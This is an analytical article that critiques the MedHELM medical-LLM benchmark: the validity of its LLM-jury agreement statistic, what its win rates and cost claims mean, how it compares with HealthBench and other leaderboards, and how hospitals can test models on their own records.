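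In the preprint, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) called 0.47 "good agreement" and said it established the jury as a valid stand-in for clinicians. In the journal version, they conceded that the figure may appear modest, but still said in the discussion that the jury agreed with clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

The data don't support that claim. The pooled difference is 0.05, and the jury's interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury did better than the clinicians on MEDIQA but worse on ACI-Bench. The clinicians' pooled figure is also lower than their figure on either benchmark, so the jury's lead depends partly on how the team combined the two sets. The jury isn't clearly better than simpler automated metrics either. ROUGE-L, which counts shared words, was closer to the clinicians on ACI-Bench, and BERTScore, which compares meanings, was slightly closer on MEDIQA.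 The jury is ahead overall because it was second best on both benchmarks.

The ICC also doesn't measure whether the jury scores answers higher or lower than clinicians do, which a hospital would want to know. Before calculating it, the team averaged each rater's three ratings of an answer, then subtracted the rater's own mean and divided by the rater's standard deviation. Suppose one clinician's averages for three answers are 3, 4 and 5, and another's are 2, 2.5 and 3. After standardization, both have scores of −1, 0 and 1, so they agree perfectly. This is reasonable for ranking answers, since some raters are stricter than others or use a narrower part of the scale. But a jury that rated every answer a full point too high would have the same ICC, so the validation can't establish that a 4 from the jury is equivalent to a 4 from a clinician.

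The team used a type of ICC that estimates the reliability of two raters' average score, which is higher than the agreement between the raters themselves. For two raters with standardized scores and a correlation of r, this ICC equals 2r/(1 + r). An ICC of 0.47 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the jury and the clinicians.

The comparison also favors the jury, because the team compared it with the average of the clinicians who rated each answer, but compared the clinicians with one another in pairs. Averaging cancels out some individual differences, such as one clinician's strong preference for brevity or another's misreading of a sentence, so an average is easier to agree with than a single person. As a rough estimate, if two clinicians rated each answer and all clinicians were equally reliable, a pairwise ICC of 0.43 would imply an ICC of about 0.50 between a third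 clinician and the average of the other two. By that standard, the jury's 0.47 is about as good as another clinician or slightly worse. The team could test this properly by leaving out one clinician at a time and comparing both that clinician and the jury with the rest.

### Which judgments a jury can make

Clinicians checked the jury on two of the 13 open-ended benchmarks, and neither involves a long record. To grade a MedAlign answer, a judge may have to find a single laboratory value among tens of thousands of tokens. The jury's agreement with clinicians on visit notes and patients' questions is little evidence of whether the judges can find such a value in a long record.

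Other studies suggest that results from one task don't carry over reliably to another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, some of which compared language-model judges with human experts. It found that agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot by task. It also lists the judges' known biases, including a preference for longer answers and for fluent but weak reasoning.

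*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports the best recent result for a jury of language models. The jury agreed with panels of experts more closely than a second human panel did, and was less likely to make severe errors. However, the second panel scored only 30 cases, while the jury's figures are based on 300 diagnoses, so the second panel's figures are less certain.

A jury can be reliable for one kind of judgment and unreliable for another, even on the same task. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), three models and two physicians labeled 95 simulated emergency conversations by how a model responded to a patient's pressure. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had given in. But one physician judged that the model had avoided the issue in 5% of the conversations and the other in 11%, while the jury never used that label. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by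 Williams and colleagues that compared five judges with clinicians. The best judge matched human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and a jury improved agreement only a little. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

MedHELM's team averaged the ratings for accuracy, completeness and clarity before measuring how well the jury agreed with clinicians. The jury could match clinicians well on completeness and poorly on accuracy, and readers couldn't tell from the ICC of 0.47. Hospitals that run their own tests can choose their own judges and criteria. CRFM's *MedHELM* documentation explains how, and gives an example that adds a rating for safety. A hospital could keep the models it is comparing off the jury and have its clinicians check a sample of the accuracy and safety ratings. It would still have to look at those ratings separately,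 because the software's final score is a simple mean of all the ratings.

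## How to read MedHELM's results when choosing a model

One purpose of MedHELM is to help health systems choose a model for a particular task. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* compares nine models from 2024 and early 2025. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's o3-mini ranked highest. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

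| Model | Win rate | Macro-average | Cost of running the benchmarks | Cost including the jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.75 | $892 | $1,850 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.77 | $802 | $1,761 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.74 | $780 | $1,572 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 | $769 | $1,538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.74 | $648 | $1,414 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.71 | $43 | $815 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.71 | $39 | $805 |
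| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.70 | $173 | $940 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.68 | $360 | $1,132 |

The macro-average is the mean of a model's 37 benchmark scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every benchmark has the same weight, so one with 67 counseling conversations counts as much as one with 1,000 exam questions. The paper's text swaps the macro-averages of the two Claude models, but the models are nearly tied based on their individual scores.

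### What a win rate measures

MedHELM compares each model with the eight others on 37 benchmarks, for a total of 296 comparisons per model. DeepSeek R1's win rate of 0.66 means it won about 195 of them. MedHELM counts a tie as a win for both models, but ties must have been rare, because the nine win rates average 0.50 and frequent ties would have raised that average.

A narrow win counts as much as a large one. GPT-4o scored 0.32 at writing database queries and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.08. On CDI-QA, which asks whether a patient already had a certain condition on admission, GPT-4o scored 0.59 and DeepSeek R1 0.58. Each result gave GPT-4o one win, although the CDI-QA gap is only about ten questions in 1,000 and could easily be due to chance. The benchmark for matching patients to clinical trials has 86 items, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 1.2 percentage points, which may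 decide a comparison.

Bedi, Cui and colleagues write that a power analysis confirmed the differences between models were statistically meaningful. Their analysis estimates the smallest difference each benchmark could reliably detect. Some of the observed differences are probably larger than that and others smaller, so a hospital would have to compare the two for the benchmark it cares about.

A model's win rate also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model A beats model B on 20 of 37 benchmarks, so A's win rate is 0.54 and B's is 0.46. Then the team adds model C, which loses to B on every benchmark but beats A on ten. A now has 47 wins out of 74 (0.64) and B has 54 (0.73). B now ranks above A, although neither model's benchmark scores have changed.

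The macro-average, unlike the win rate, reflects the size of the differences between models' scores. The best and worst models differ by 0.09 in macro-average, compared with 0.43 in win rate. GPT-4o has the same macro-average as Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite its lower win rate. Neither figure shows whether a model is good enough for a hospital to use, since the best model on a task can still do it badly.

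### Strong at writing, weak at administration?

The nine models' average scores differ considerably between the five categories of work. So does the way MedHELM scores them.

| Category | Range across the nine models | Benchmarks scored by the jury |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 | 5 of 8 |
| Clinical note generation | 0.74–0.85 | 6 of 6 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 | 0 of 6 |
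| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 | 2 of 12 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 | 0 of 5 |

Bedi, Cui and colleagues attribute the pattern to the tasks. They say models are naturally good at free text, while structured problems require medical knowledge and logic, and administrative work may involve information that wasn't in the models' training data. But the two highest-scoring categories also rely most on the jury. All six note-writing benchmarks use jury ratings, while all five administrative ones use exact match or F1.

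MedHELM's scores for notes and administration aren't on equivalent scales. The judges' average rating was about 4.2 out of 5, or roughly 0.8 on MedHELM's scale, and a flawed note can still score well, while a billing code is either on the reference list or not. A score of 0.80 for notes and 0.60 for administration therefore doesn't mean that a model's notes are more useful than its administrative work.

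Patient communication allows a rough check because it uses both scoring methods. Across the nine models, its five jury-scored benchmarks average 0.83 and its three exact-match benchmarks average 0.80. So exact match doesn't always produce low scores, but those three benchmarks consist of yes-or-no questions, and guessing would get about half of them right.

The administrative average also depends heavily on the billing-code benchmark, where the models scored between 0.19 and 0.35. Without it, the range for administration rises to 0.62–0.70, close to research and decision support. Some of the weakness is real, however. On CDI-QA, another yes-or-no test, the models scored between 0.47 and 0.60, while random guessing would average 0.50.

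Calculation and database queries were difficult for every model too. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 on MedCalc-Bench and from 0.07 to 0.32 on EHRSQL. GPT-4o, fifth in the overall ranking, was the best at database queries, while DeepSeek R1, one of the two overall leaders, was third from last. A research department that picked a model by win rate could end up with one of the worst for its purpose.

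### Does Claude cost 15% less?

According to the paper's abstract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved results comparable to the reasoning models at 15% lower computational cost. The 15% comes from comparing its total of $1,572 with DeepSeek R1's $1,850. Both totals include the fees for the three judges, which a hospital using the model wouldn't pay. Without those fees, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $780 and DeepSeek R1 cost $892, a difference of 13%. Compared with o3-mini, which had the same win rate as DeepSeek R1, the saving was only 3%.

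Jury fees make other cost differences in the table look much smaller. With the fees, DeepSeek R1 cost 2.3 times as much as GPT-4o mini, but without them it cost 23 times as much. A hospital that processes thousands of notes a day would care about the second figure. These costs are upper limits, because the team assumed every answer used the maximum number of output tokens. They also use prices from May 2025, so a buyer should redo the calculation with current prices and the typical length of its own documents.

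Some hospitals may prefer a small model that runs on their own computers, which saves money and keeps patient data on site. Bedi, Cui and colleagues tried three on the public and gated benchmarks: Qwen-2.5-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and MedGemma-4b, which Google built for medical use. The jury gave the models' visit notes 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, but none of the models scored above 0.10 on MedCalc-Bench. Processing the long patient records also required more memory than the team's local hardware had.

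Phi-3.5-mini scored exactly 0 on MedHallu, a set of two-option questions about whether an answer contains made-up information. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the zero is almost certainly another case of Phi not answering in the required form.

### Do general rankings carry over to medicine?

Bedi, Cui and colleagues also compared MedHELM with LM Arena, a general ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was at the 86th percentile on LM Arena but the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o was at the 80th on LM Arena but the 56th on MedHELM. They conclude that general benchmarks can't reliably predict performance on medical tasks.

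LM Arena ranked 224 models, many of them weak, while MedHELM ranked nine strong ones, so a good model can lose dozens of percentile points just by moving to the smaller group. A fairer comparison would rank only the six models for which the paper gives positions on both leaderboards.

| Model | Position among the six on LM Arena | Position among the six on MedHELM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 1 |
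| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 |

The models rank differently on general and medical tasks. The largest change is o3-mini's rise from fifth to second. Gemini 2.0 Flash drops two places, and GPT-4o, which supposedly lost 24 points, moves up one. It therefore makes sense to test models on medical tasks, but six models are too few to establish how well a general ranking predicts a medical one.

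### HealthBench and other comparisons

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. A model writes a reply, and another model grades it against criteria written by physicians. Bedi, Cui and colleagues argue that this tests the model as an advice line for patients, with no follow-up questions and no human supervision. They think the criteria reward exhaustive, cautious answers, which isn't what a clinician wants from an assistant. HealthBench also leaves out structured work, such as reviewing orders and writing notes.

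They describe HealthBench's conversations as single-turn, while *Grading Dimensions*, a comparison of medical benchmarks, lists a multi-turn format among HealthBench's strengths. Both descriptions make sense if a conversation contains several messages but the model writes only the last one.

Another of their objections, that HealthBench results mostly concern GPT models, is weaker. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported scores of 0.60 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.54 for xAI's Grok 3, and also included a Gemini model. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026) listed scores on a related test of 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, citing OpenAI as the source. Those three models are newer than any in the MedHELM paper.

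HealthBench is better than MedHELM in at least two respects. Its criteria are specific to each conversation, whereas MedHELM's judges apply the same three criteria to every item in a benchmark. The MedHELM team acknowledges that criteria for individual items could improve its evaluation. HealthBench also compares models directly with physicians. GPT-4.1 and o3 matched or exceeded the physicians' replies in all five areas assessed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the format may favor the models.

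*Grading Dimensions* points out that HealthBench's data are entirely synthetic and that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades competing models. MedHELM uses real records, and its judges come from three companies. A hospital would probably learn more from HealthBench if it wants a chatbot for patients, and more from MedHELM if it wants help with discharge summaries.

*BRIDGE*, another leaderboard for clinical text, lists versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with reasoning on and off as separate entries, which is useful because a buyer has to choose that setting as well as the model. Bedi, Cui and colleagues say BRIDGE doesn't use real patient records, although its full title includes the phrase "real-world clinical practice text".

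### What the ranking leaves out

MedHELM has no common human baseline. Some of its benchmarks came with earlier estimates of human performance, but those estimates were based on different tasks, participants and scoring methods. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a score of 0.35 on billing codes is far below what its own coders would get under the same scoring rule. MedHELM also doesn't compare the models with conventional prediction software, so the results don't help a hospital decide whether to replace an existing readmission model.

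The team also did not systematically test calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, about 90 are right. Staff could then review the uncertain cases and spend less time on the rest. With a poorly calibrated model, they would have to check everything or accept errors without warning. MedHELM also has no data on patient outcomes.

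Two studies from 2026 illustrate how much the choice of test can matter. Darwin Research's *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026) summarizes the first, which appeared in Nature Medicine in June. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialized products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on three medical benchmarks, including a set of 500 MedQA questions. But in the study by Feng, Patel and colleagues, which used real clinicians' queries, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5. The studies tested different versions of GPT, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a buyer who had read only one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other setting.

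### The leaderboard since publication

The ranking in the paper was out of date soon after it appeared. By February 5, 2026, GPT-5 led the online leaderboard with a win rate of 0.703, followed by o4-mini with 0.697, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), a question on a forecasting site. The rise from 0.66 to 0.703 doesn't measure progress, because the models were compared against different sets of models. GPT-5's lead of 0.006 was also tiny. With 13 models and 37 benchmarks, each model would have 444 comparisons, and the lead would amount to fewer than three of them.

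MedHELM's release v4.0.0 includes 13 models, according to Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA*, part of a database that records whether each model answered each question correctly. The database marks MedQA as saturated, or too easy to separate the best models, but not *MedHELM EHRSQL* or *MedHELM Medbullets*. Like MedQA, Medbullets consists of questions in the style of the US licensing exam, so some exam questions can still distinguish between models.

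HELM, the framework behind the leaderboard, went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* says that volunteers will maintain the code as time allows and that the leaderboards will stay online without new evaluations. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists MedHELM's among those leaderboards, so Stanford's ranking can't include any model released after June. The freeze also appears to mean that outsiders can no longer have a model tested on the private datasets and its scores published.

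Development continues in a separate MedHELM package, with its code in an account belonging to the company Pacific AI. Version 0.8.0 came out in September 2026. Its documentation describes the package as an independent collaboration between Stanford Medicine, Microsoft and other partners. The installation guide covers nine datasets, none of them administrative. The developers are considering adding HealthBench and want to make it easier for hospitals to use their own private data. They say they maintain a medical leaderboard, but the documentation doesn't include scores or list the models they have tested. Before relying on any MedHELM ranking, a hospital should check its date and whether it includes the exact model version the hospital is being offered.

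### How a hospital can use MedHELM

A single benchmark is usually the most useful part of MedHELM for a buyer. A hospital that wants help with billing codes should start with MIMIC-IV Billing Code and ignore the overall win rate. The best F1 score on that benchmark was 0.35. If precision and recall were equal, about two-thirds of the model's codes would be wrong, and it would miss about two-thirds of the correct ones. A newer model may do much better, but the hospital would need evidence of that before letting the software submit claims.

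A hospital should then look at how the benchmark scores answers. EHRSHOT tests whether a model can predict events such as readmission within 30 days, and it is scored by exact match. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.22 and GPT-4o mini 0.91. The small Qwen model scored 0.81, higher than eight of the nine large models. These differences may have little to do with skill at prediction. If one patient in ten returns within 30 days, a program that always answers "no" scores 0.90 but identifies none of the patients who return. For this task, a hospital should check what share of readmissions the model catches and how many false alarms it raises.

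The next test should use the hospital's own records. Following CRFM's guide, the hospital writes a prompt, puts its cases and reference answers into a spreadsheet, and lists the models and metrics in short configuration files. The guide's ten-question example is enough to check that the software works, but too small to compare models. With 200 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. HELM also advises users to test its scenarios and models before relying on them, because changes by model providers may break them.

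Staff should test both models on the same cases and focus on those where only one is right. Suppose there are 24 such cases out of 200, and model A is right in 18 and model B in six. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so A is probably better. Staff should still read A's errors, because one missed drug allergy may matter more than several clumsy sentences.

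A model that does well on local records is ready for a supervised trial. It could first run in the background for a few weeks, with its suggestions hidden from the staff who make the decisions. If it still does well, coders or clinicians could see the suggestions and approve or correct each one. The hospital should decide in advance what to measure, such as minutes per chart, the share of suggestions staff change, and the errors they miss. It should also set an error rate at which it would stop the trial. Comparing these figures with those of a similar group working without the model would show whether the model saves time when the time spent checking its work is included.
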